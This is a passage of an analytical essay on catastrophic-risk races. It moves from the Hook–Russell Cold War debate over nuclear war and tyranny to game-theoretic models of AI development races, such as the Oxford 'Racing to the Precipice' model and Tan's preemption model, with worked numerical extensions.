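Governments also took positions that their voters did not support. According to Time's *Aristotle & the Bomb*, Lord Home, the British foreign secretary, said after talks with his Soviet counterpart that the Russians now understood that the West was fully prepared to fight a nuclear war for Berlin. Only one Briton in eight thought Berlin was worth a nuclear war. Time described the British and French publics as "not very willing" to fight over the city the same week their governments delivered a tough warning to Khrushchev.

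Home may have been bluffing, or he may have thought a firm warning carried little risk. In either case, the Gallup figures would have been a poor guide to what his government would do, or to what voters would accept once a crisis began. When Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, he warned of a worldwide nuclear war in which even victory would be ashes. Within hours, Gallup polled 553 adults who had heard the speech, and 84% approved of the blockade.

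### Hook and Russell

In 1958 two philosophers argued in The New Leader, an American magazine, about how likely each disaster was and how long it would last, questions that pollsters had left out. One of them, Bertrand Russell, the first president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, was ready to disarm even if the Soviet Union did not. According to a summary in Time that February, he and the writer Philip Toynbee thought the West would probably fall under Communist control if it disarmed, but they preferred this to the risk of a nuclear war. Christianity Today quoted the summary with disgust.

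Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist, attacked this position in "A Foreign Policy for Survival" on 7 April. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 6733* (2004) shows that the magazine sent Russell a copy three days later. The two were still arguing in July, when a double issue carried Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats", according to another record at the Archives.

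Hook held that some forms of rule are bad enough that free people should risk annihilation to avoid them. He expected that a West visibly prepared to fight would probably never have to. Hook (1962), in his contribution to *The Cold War and the West*, called it "patently absurd" to think that the only options were nuclear war and surrender, since the world then had neither. He thought the balance of terror could last until both sides agreed to disarm under inspection. He also warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead", which could happen if two Communist powers fought a nuclear war. Waskow (1961), in *Civil defense*, applied a similar test to fallout shelters, asking how a policy would change the likelihood of each disaster.

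Russell answered that tyranny can end and extinction cannot.

Someone can accept Hook's argument without thinking that Communist rule is worse than death. Suppose that peace with freedom is worth 100, Communist rule 50 and extinction 0, and that disarming alone has an 80% chance of bringing Communist rule and otherwise leaves peace with freedom. Disarming is then worth 60, and keeping the weapons is better if the risk of extinction is below 40%. If Communist rule is worth 95, the limit drops to 4%. To recommend disarmament, Russell had to believe either that nuclear war was quite likely or that Communist rule, taken over the whole future, was not much worse than freedom. He believed the first, and his point about reversibility is an argument for the second.

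There has been no nuclear war since, which counts somewhat in Hook's favor, although Schelling's warning about Russian roulette applies here too.

Russell's willingness to threaten war depended heavily on how much damage he expected a war to do. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, he favored threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), he defended himself against the charge of inconsistency. He liked Communism no better than before, but he now expected a war to destroy everyone.

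Hook also faces a moral objection that his probabilities do not address. *To the Summit—Reluctantly*, an editorial in the journal Worldview, recalled Hannah Arendt's remark that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself, but not for the whole human race. A second Worldview editorial, *Quick and the Dead* (1958), agreed and said it would side with Russell if it had to choose. Hook could reply that surrender also binds people who never agreed to it, including future generations. But those generations would at least exist, and might one day overthrow their rulers.

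### If the tyranny were permanent

Russell's argument depends heavily on whether people could later regain their freedom, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose humanity has a hundred centuries ahead of it, and that a free century is worth 1, a century of tyranny −1, and extinction 0. A conquest followed by two centuries of tyranny and ninety-eight of freedom is then worth 96, compared with 100 for uninterrupted freedom. The critical risk is therefore 4%, and Russell is right to concede if resisting carries a higher risk of extinction than that. This holds even though he and Hook agree that life under the tyranny is worse than no life at all.

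If the tyranny lasts for all hundred centuries, it is worth −100, and any risk of extinction is preferable. Russell can then defend surrender only by arguing that life under such a regime would still be worth living. If a century of it were worth 0.2, the critical risk would be 80%. If a century is again worth −1, even a 10% chance that the tyranny never ends raises the critical risk from 4% to about 24%.

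Hook (1962) gave reasons to fear that worldwide Communist rule would be permanent. He argued that people could not resist it as Europeans had resisted Hitler, because Hitler still had free or hostile countries to contend with. He also argued that a Communist dictatorship would set up a fake underground to catch the real one, and that a government that alone possessed nuclear weapons could order a region to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed.

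This last point is particularly awkward for Russell, who argued in *Has Man a Future?* (1961) that humanity's long-term survival required a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. If such a government became tyrannical, its subjects would face the problem Hook described.

Russell's argument also depends on nuclear war causing extinction. If survivors could rebuild a free civilization in five centuries, and we count those centuries as worth nothing, a nuclear war would be worth 95, barely worse than two centuries of tyranny. The critical risk would then rise from 4% to 80%. Mao had relied on similar reasoning in Moscow when he predicted that the population would recover.

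Communist rule in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union collapsed between 1989 and 1991, just over thirty years after the exchange in The New Leader. Russell was right that a Communist tyranny could end. But those governments existed alongside richer and freer countries that their citizens could see and sometimes flee to, while Hook worried about a tyranny with no such neighbors.

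## The 2013 Oxford model of an AI race, extended to unequal rivals

Hook and Russell disagreed about how likely nuclear war was, but neither had much power over the odds, whereas each contestant in a technology race affects the odds of catastrophe by deciding how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a short model of that decision. Many later models of AI races extend it or depart from it.

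### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

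A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's enmity, between 0 and 1. Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity toward one another. They noted that teams with an enmity above 1 would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they did not analyze that case.

Enmity in this model equals critical risk, since setting W = 1, Q = 1 − e and K = 0 in the formula (W − Q)/(W − K) gives e. A team with an enmity of 0.5 would therefore accept up to a 50% risk of disaster rather than concede to a perfectly safe rival. The model also needs no new parameter for a team that minds every disaster less than its rivals do, because rescaling that team's payoffs so that success is 1 and disaster is 0 gives it a higher enmity.

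Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. The authors solved the model under three assumptions about what the teams know.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s. Reducing s by a small ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or full safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is above 1.

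If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the most capable teams take the most care. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the winner's safety depends on the size of its lead. For two teams, the formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| μ | Enmity | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
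|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The authors were surprised that complete ignorance was always safest. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. With public information, the winner is reckless whenever the second team is close behind. Both become rarer as μ grows, but the chance that every team is weak falls faster, so public information is more dangerous when μ is large. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With μ = 2, an enmity of 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60%.

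In 2013 the authors thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Companies that now release models for anyone to test are much closer to the public case.

### The team that is behind sets the risk

The public case is also the easiest one to extend to unequal rivals. Suppose there are two teams and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost s − D, which is also what winning would be worth to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut as long as

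$$(1-e)s \ge s-D, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{D}{e}.$$

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. To win, the follower would have to lower its own safety level to 0.2. It would gain nothing by doing so, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own, and a 20% chance of its own success is therefore worth exactly as much to it as a 40% chance of the leader's.

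When the two teams have different enmities, the e in this calculation is the follower's. The leader's enmity drops out because the leader always does better by winning at the higher safety level its lead allows than by losing. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can keep the risk down to 20% if the follower's enmity is 0.25, but must accept a risk of 80% to win if the follower's enmity is 1.

In Powell's model of a nuclear crisis, the more cautious side limits the risk by giving in. In the extended race model, the weaker side determines the risk, whether or not it is the more cautious one. A cautious leader has to run a large risk if its rival is fearless, while a fearless leader runs a small risk if its rival is cautious. The second result may be unrealistic, because the model assumes that the only drawback of safety is lost speed. Even a leader that barely minds a disaster therefore takes every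 precaution it can without losing its lead, which a real developer with that attitude might not do.

D/e is also the best case for the leader. If both teams choose at the same time, a follower that expects to lose gives up nothing by choosing a lower safety level, and the leader then has to lower its own to stay ahead. Any level between D and D/e can be an equilibrium. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a reason to expect D/e. It adds luck to the model, so a follower has some chance of winning from behind and has to care how safe its own system is. As luck becomes less and less important, the leader's safety approaches D/e.

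Raising enmity above 1 does not push the leader's safety below D, because a follower at zero safety cannot cut it further and still trails a leader whose safety is D. With a lead of 0.2, the risk is therefore 80% whether enmity is 1 or 5. This assumes that a losing team cannot cause a disaster. In reality, a team that preferred disaster to defeat would have other options, such as running its own unsafe system after it had lost.

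Enmities as high as 1 may be rare anyway. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model in which conquest by a rival state is as bad as nuclear war or disempowerment by a misaligned AI, but calls this probably unrealistic, because states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs.

### Adding a preference for one's own disaster

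In the Oxford model, every team's payoff from a disaster is 0, whichever team causes it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) draws attention to this assumption, and Emery-Xu and colleagues defend a similar one on the grounds that "igniting the atmosphere would be equally bad for all states". Although the damage would be the same for everyone, Harris thinks some AI builders would mind it less if their own system survived them.

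The extension made here, which is not in Armstrong and colleagues' paper, adds that owner preference to the public case. The follower values a disaster caused by its own system at d, somewhere between 0 and e, and still values a disaster caused by the leader's system at 0. If the follower undercuts a leader at safety s, it succeeds with a probability of about s − D and otherwise gets d. Undercutting is then worth

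$$(s-D)+(1-s+D)\,d,$$

while conceding is still worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal at

$$s=\frac{D(1-d)-d}{e-d}.$$

The leader can also always keep a safety level of D, for the reason given above, so its highest safe level is the larger of D and this fraction, up to a maximum of 1.

The table compares the case of an owner preference with the case of a follower that minds every disaster less, no matter who causes it. The lead is 0.2, and the follower values the leader's success at 0.5.

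| Value the follower puts on disaster | Risk if this applies to its own disaster only | Risk if this applies to every disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 64% |

A small owner preference has a large effect because the follower's gamble usually ends in disaster. Undercutting a leader at 0.4 means accepting an 80% chance of causing a disaster, so valuing that disaster at 0.1 instead of 0 raises the gamble's value from 0.2 to 0.28, while conceding is still worth 0.2. If the follower instead minds every disaster less, conceding also becomes more attractive because the leader might cause a disaster too, and this offsets much of the effect.

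At d = 0.1, the leader's safety is already at its minimum of 0.2. The follower then gets 0.1 from conceding to the leader, the same as it would get from a disaster of its own. In general, the leader reaches its minimum safety when d = D(1 − e). A stronger owner preference adds no further risk in the model, just as enmity above 1 adds none.

These figures assume the leader knows how the follower feels. Suppose the leader believes d is 0 when it is actually 0.05, and so keeps its safety at 0.4. The follower then undercuts it at just below 0.2 and wins. The risk is 80%, compared with 69% if the leader had known. This mistake would be easy to make, since builders have reason to hide an owner preference.

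An owner preference would also weaken one of the remedies for racing. Bova and colleagues studied a windfall clause, under which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If all firms join, losing the race is less bad, because some of the winner's profits go to causes the losers also value. Suppose a follower has an enmity of 0.8 and regards donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. If the winner gives away half of its prize, the follower behaves as though its enmity were 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, the risk falls from 75% to 60%. But the clause also shrinks the prize, and a firm cannot donate the satisfaction of having built humanity's successor. If the follower values its own disaster at 0.05, the same clause lowers the risk only from 80% to about 71%.

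The calculation shows that even a slight owner preference could matter. A builder could rate its own disaster as almost as terrible as anyone else's and still force a more careful leader to take much greater risks. This isn't evidence that any developer has such a preference. The numbers for D, e and d are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real company.

### Laggards, luck and secrecy

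Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a closer race can be safer, whereas in the Oxford model a smaller lead always means more danger. In their model, players progress through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period a player can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A player at the top level can deploy without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, with e below 1.

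A laggard with moderate enmity, or one whose technology is too poor to win, waits until it has caught up. But a hostile laggard with fairly good technology deploys it immediately, because it may not get another chance. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely, so the overall risk would fall. The leader may also take more risks to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

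The two models disagree about close races because capability only makes a team faster in the Oxford model, while in Stafford and colleagues' model it also makes a system of a given power safer to use. In both models, though, a hostile team that is somewhat behind is a serious source of danger. Stafford and colleagues give the two players the same enmity and the same loss from disaster. With an owner preference, the laggard would have less to lose by gambling, so it would presumably gamble at lower levels of enmity too.

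Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a two-player race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

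Players were no less careful when the maximum risk was 60% than when it was 90%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, but this result is fragile because it came from an exploratory analysis and was statistically significant in only one of its two fullest versions. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone.

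Emery-Xu and colleagues were more interested in what rivals know about each other, but their model also adds luck. The amount of luck depends on a number, m, called decisiveness. When m is high, even a small lead almost guarantees victory. In the original Oxford model, two teams that know they are exactly equal choose zero safety at any enmity above zero. With luck, they choose more safety, because cutting corners is less tempting when it only slightly improves their chance of winning. Their safety is 2/(me), where e is enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, that is 0.4 if m is 10 and 0.8 if m is 5.

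This changes the Oxford paper's warning about information. The race is still at least as safe when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, as when each team knows only its own. But making capabilities public reduces the risk when luck matters enough, because teams that learn they are far behind stop racing so hard. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public information was the more dangerous option only when m was above 6.

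The paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States had 40 intercontinental missiles by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The episode shows that exaggeration can provoke a rival to build more, but it's weaker evidence that the rival will neglect safety, which is the model's subject.

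Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster, whoever causes it. They suggest that democracies would mind a disaster more than autocracies would, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. The risk then rises when more of the racers are autocracies. A democracy also takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. This second result applies to any cautious state or company whose rival minds disaster less, even if the claim about regimes is wrong.

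A rival may also be reckless because it thinks there is little danger. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of another race model, subsidizing the safety-conscious player is typically better if its competitor sees almost no risk of disaster. If the competitor is only moderately less worried, subsidizing it instead can sometimes work better.

All these models leave out things that matter in a real race. In the Oxford game, for instance, each player decides only once. By contrast, firms in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can watch each other and decide when to stop, and those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can pause.

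### Does safety really slow developers down?

In the score c − s, every increase in safety reduces speed. Without this tradeoff, a team has no reason to neglect safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, says explicitly that the race drives safety down to a minimum if alignment work slows the growth of capabilities.

Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax, and they usually measure it by testing whether safety training makes a model worse at other tasks, which it often does. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which safer reasoning models had lost more of their general ability, and concludes that even methods designed to reduce the loss leave a slight one. But the loss can be very small. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained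 Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a training method that improved safety with almost no decline on seven tests of general capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found only a marginal effect on capability from adding synthetic data to a model's early training. After reviewing several kinds of evidence, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

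Some people go further and argue that safety work makes AI more capable. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* compares alignment to the design of the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first dismissed that design's emphasis on light weight as naive. The company has an interest in persuading investors of this argument, but it is plausible for some kinds of safety, such as making an AI follow instructions, which customers want.

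Test scores measure only part of what a developer gives up for safety, however. A company can train a harmless model with no loss of ability and still fall behind if it spends three months checking whether the model is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. Safety work also uses money, computers and researchers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race in which each firm divides a fixed budget between speed and safety. In this model, giving firms more resources can sometimes make the outcome safer if there are few firms, because they can spend more on both, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*,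 found that competition doesn't always speed up deployment, because a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments.

If each unit of safety in the Oxford model reduces speed by only half a unit, a lead of 0.2 protects the leader as well as a lead of 0.4 did before. With an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster then falls from 60% to 20%. If the follower also has an owner preference, valuing its own disaster at 0.1, the risk falls from 80% to 35%. A smaller trade-off between safety and speed therefore helps even against a rival with an owner preference, and it doesn't require changing what the rival wants.

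Stafford and colleagues give an example in which this remedy backfires. With an enmity of 0.3, both players hold back their most powerful systems if deploying one carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If safety research cuts that risk below 17%, both deploy them at every stage, and the overall risk of disaster rises. The problem is smaller between bitter enemies, who would have deployed the more dangerous systems anyway.

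## A 2025 model in which a shared catastrophe does not deter

In the Oxford model, a follower that holds back lets the leader take more care. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026) studies a race in which holding back makes nobody safer, because the rival would deploy its own AI at once with the same chance of catastrophe. It concludes that players in this position ignore the harm from a catastrophe when they decide whether to deploy, however great they think that harm would be.

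### Why the cost of catastrophe cancels

Two players, which Tan takes to be the United States and China, can each deploy an AGI at any time. The AGI is worth V, which changes as the technology develops, and deploying it costs I. It works safely with probability p, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. Safety research raises p over time, but both players have the same p at any given moment. The player who deploys first is the leader. The other becomes the follower and gets a share S of the value if the AGI is safe. Their expected payoffs are

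$$\text{leader: } (1-S)pV-(1-p)D-I, \qquad \text{follower: } SpV-(1-p)D.$$

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both, so it drops out when a player compares them. As long as S is below one half, leading is better than following once V exceeds

$$\frac{I}{(1-2S)\,p}.$$

Tan assumes that the winner takes almost everything, so S is roughly zero and the threshold is I/p. If p is 0.8 and I is 10, a player with V above 12.5 would rather deploy than be beaten to it, whether D is 100 or a million.

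Deploying is better for the leader than a world in which nobody deploys only if V exceeds [I + (1 − p)D]/p, which is 37.5 when D is 100. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". If V is 20, for example, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so each player deploys if it can, though both would prefer that nobody did. A worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy against their own interests. Doubling D to 200 raises the top of the range to 62.5 and leaves the bottom at 12.5.

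Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. Let p now be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and suppose that not striking keeps the peace, which is worth 0. Only a government that strikes then risks the damage of war, so the threshold for a first strike is [I + (1 − p)D]/p. With the same numbers, the threshold is 37.5, and it rises with D. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan wrote that in the AGI race mutually assured destruction "is no longer a deterrent; it is merely a baseline condition".

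The contrast depends on what each player expects to happen if it waits, and even in a nuclear standoff a player may expect waiting to end in disaster. Castro expected that an invasion of Cuba would lead to nuclear war whoever struck first. In Tan's AGI race, both players are always in that position.

### When players mind catastrophe unequally

Tan gives both players the same catastrophe cost, D, and leaves unequal costs to future research. His result still holds if the players differ only in how much they mind any catastrophe. Suppose D is 10 for one player and 1,000 for the other. Each player compares its own payoffs from leading and following, and its D cancels. Both therefore have a threshold of 12.5 and behave the same way, even though one minds human extinction far more than the other. In the nuclear version, their thresholds would be 15 and 262.5.

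An owner preference changes this. The following extension is made here and is not in Tan's paper. Let Do be what a catastrophe caused by the player's own system costs that player, and Dr the cost of one caused by the rival's system. With a winner-takes-all prize, leading is worth pV − (1 − p)Do − I and following is worth −(1 − p)Dr, so the threshold is

$$\frac{I-(1-p)(D_r-D_o)}{p}.$$

With p at 0.8, I at 10 and Dr at 100, the threshold is 12.5 if Do is also 100. It falls to 7.5 if Do is 80 and to 0 if Do is 50. In the last case, the player invests 10 to replace a 20% chance of losing 100 with a 20% chance of losing 50. This reduces its expected loss by 10, so the player would break even even if its AGI were worth nothing.

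The severity of the catastrophe now matters again, but a worse catastrophe lowers a player's threshold instead of raising it. If a player minds its own catastrophe 10% less than the rival's, its threshold is 10 when its loss from the rival's catastrophe would be 100, and 0 when that loss would be 500. Greater danger can also lower the threshold, and does so whenever Dr exceeds Do by more than I. When p falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold of a player with Do at 80 falls from 7.5 to 0. For a player with no owner preference, it rises from 12.5 to 20, because the prize has become less likely.

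### The saviour premium

Tan also considers a player that wants to be first because it thinks its own AGI is safer than the rival's. Such a player considers a catastrophe equally bad whoever causes it, but thinks one is less likely if it leads. Tan cites public statements by the heads of several AI companies as examples of this belief. If the chances of safe success are p for the player's own system and q for the rival's, being first brings an extra benefit of D(p − q), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The threshold becomes [I − D(p − q)]/p.

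A very small difference in perceived safety is enough to lower the threshold. With p at 0.8 and D at 100, the threshold falls to 7.5 if the player thinks the rival's system is 76% likely to be safe, and to 0 if the player thinks it is 70% likely. An owner preference produced the same thresholds.

Enmity can also have this effect. Tan's article for the Lowy Institute describes defeat as a loss of sovereignty, but his model gives a follower whose rival succeeds safely a payoff of zero, the same as if no AGI had been built. If the rival's safe success instead costs the follower M, the threshold for V becomes I/p − M, so an M of 5 lowers it to 7.5. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* assumes in its model that conquest is as bad as catastrophe. Under that assumption, M would be 100 and a player would deploy at any value of V.

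If a company deployed when V was 8, an outsider could not tell which of these motives it had. In principle, its reaction to new information could help distinguish them. Convincing evidence that the rival was equally safe would raise the self-styled saviour's threshold to 12.5 and leave the other two at 7.5. If both systems then became perfectly safe, the threshold would be 10 for the builder with the owner preference, which could no longer gain by causing the catastrophe itself, and 5 for the builder who hated losing.

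In practice, nobody has good enough evidence about a rival's safety to apply this test, and a builder who likes the idea of having made humanity's successor has a motive to reject whatever evidence there is. Such a builder may also sincerely come to believe that its own system is safer.

The saviour premium grows with D, so the players who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry. At a D of 200, the player who thinks the rival's system is 76% safe has a threshold of only 2.5. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable AI disaster, would slow the race. Players might conclude that catastrophe is worse than they had thought, but a higher D would either cancel out of their calculations or make the saviours race harder. Tan considers only how the disaster would change players' estimates of D. They would probably also learn that their systems were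 less safe than they had believed, and a lower p raises the threshold of a player without saviour motives, though the rise from 12.5 to 20 in the example above is modest.

### Would the rival really deploy at once?

D cancels out only because the player expects the same danger whether or not it deploys. Harris thought this belief in inevitability comforted AI builders. Suppose instead that if the player waits, the rival deploys with probability r, and otherwise nobody deploys, an outcome worth 0. Each system still has an 80% chance of being safe. A further calculation for this report gives these thresholds.

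| Chance that the rival deploys (r) | Every catastrophe costs 100 | Every catastrophe costs 50 | Own costs 50, rival's costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 25 | 18.75 | 12.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 25 | 25 |

How much a player minds catastrophe in general makes no difference in the top row but a large difference in the bottom row. Owner preference adds nothing in the bottom row because the rival will not cause a catastrophe. An even chance that the rival holds back doubles the threshold of a player who counts every catastrophe as a loss of 100. A rival certain to deploy, but only after making its system 90% safe, would have the same effect.

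The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar argument with a game in which two sides each choose to build or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If one side builds, it either wins W at the other's expense or, with probability q, causes doom, which is worth −D to both. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected gain from winning is zero and both still face the risk of doom.

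If the other side is going to build, doom cancels out as it does in Tan's model, and building is better. If the other side is going to pause, building is better only when q is below W/(W + D). Above that level, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each player prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to pause too. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, the same as the critical risk for a player who values winning at 10, conceding at 0 and catastrophe at −90. A player who minded doom less would need a higher q before it preferred a mutual pause, so differences in how much the players fear doom matter again once a pause is possible.

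Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think no real opponent is certain to race whatever happens, and they take no position on what a country should do if it faced one. A country that races shows its opponent that racing may be necessary, so r partly depends on the country's own conduct, and the belief that a race is inevitable may be self-fulfilling. In mid-2025 they saw several signs that the race hadn't begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were openly available. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judged in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that assumes r is 100% is making a dangerous mistake.

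*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether the winner would take everything. A country might need a very long lead to dominate its rivals, who could shorten that lead by stealing the country's model or sabotaging its data centers. If the follower could expect a quarter of the value, Tan's threshold would rise from 12.5 to 25.

Tan's assumption about r is more plausible for companies in a crowded market. If five rivals each have an independent 50% chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is 97%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that above a critical number of firms, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three co-authors, explains this much as Tan would. She told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe affects firms "whether they're in the market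 or not", so they may as well take part and hope to win. But in the same model, if one firm can credibly commit to developing more slowly and safely, its competitors slow down too. Waiting can then reduce the danger, which is impossible under Tan's payoffs.

Tan sees the acceleration of American and Chinese AI development in 2024 and 2025 as consistent with his model. The acceleration is weak evidence for the model, because people can race when racing is not in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do, though nobody can tell from the hurry whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

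A player with a low threshold may also deploy late. Suppose a player with an owner preference has a threshold of 7.5 and knows that its rival's is 12.5. When V is 8, the player would rather deploy than be beaten, but its rival won't deploy yet. The player can continue its safety research until V approaches 12.5 and then win without shortening the race. Owner preference brings deployment forward if the player is unsure of its rival's threshold, or if both players have an owner preference and each has to fear that the other will deploy once V reaches 7.5.

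Tan accepts that monitoring could help, because a leader that could verify its rival was far from ready could wait until deploying was worthwhile in itself. But he expects monitoring to fail near the end of the race, when a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

### When the most reckless player sets the risk for everyone

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) lets each player choose how dangerous its technology is, whereas in Tan's model a player decides when to deploy and its choice does not change the chance of catastrophe. Fewer restrictions make a technology more powerful in the contest with rivals, but a technology whose power exceeds some unknown limit causes a catastrophe. All the players use their technologies, so the probability of catastrophe depends on the player with the fewest restrictions. Catastrophe is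 worth −1 to everyone, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth an amount that can differ between players.

A player that is more restrained than another reduces its own chance of winning without making the world safer, because the other player's technology already determines the risk. It therefore loosens its restrictions until it has caught up. In every equilibrium in which players don't randomize, they are all equally reckless, even if they value winning very differently.

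When players are level, each has to decide whether to go further, which would raise the risk for everyone, including itself. They can all stop only at a point where the player who values winning most, relative to catastrophe, doesn't want to go further. That player therefore determines how reckless the race becomes. If players mind every catastrophe less, this race becomes more dangerous, although the same change makes no difference in Tan's model.

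Polborn works through an example in which the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to the technology's power. For two players, the risk in the safest equilibrium is

$$\left[1+\frac{4\,(1+w/2)}{\alpha w}\right]^{-1},$$

where w is the value of winning to the keener player and α measures how decisive a small advantage in power is. If catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good for both players, w is 0.1, and with α at 3 the risk is 7%. If one of them then comes to mind catastrophe only twice as much as it values winning, w is 0.5 and the risk rises to 23%. The other player hasn't changed its mind about anything, but it takes the extra risk too. Making small advantages more decisive has an even larger effect. With w at 0.1 and α at 30, the risk is 42%, even though both players fear catastrophe far more than they want to win.

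These are the risks in the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which every player abandons restrictions completely, because a single player gains nothing by holding back if no one else does.

Polborn also found that the risk is highest with two players, provided that nobody values winning more than they mind catastrophe. With more rivals, a small increase in power is less likely to beat them all, so players have less reason to go further. With five players, a w of 0.1 and α at 3, the risk is just under 5%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found the opposite in their later model, where adding firms increases the danger because each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed. We therefore can't judge risk well from the number of competitors unless we also know what they give up for safety.

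Polborn's historical example is the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. He later said he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. If that figure is taken literally as his critical risk, he thought the loss in going from victory to catastrophe was hundreds of thousands of times as large as the loss in going from victory to defeat in the race with the Nazis. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility of turning the earth into a glowing star. If Speer remembered correctly, even Hitler took no comfort in the idea of being the one who caused the catastrophe.

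### Liability and prize-sharing

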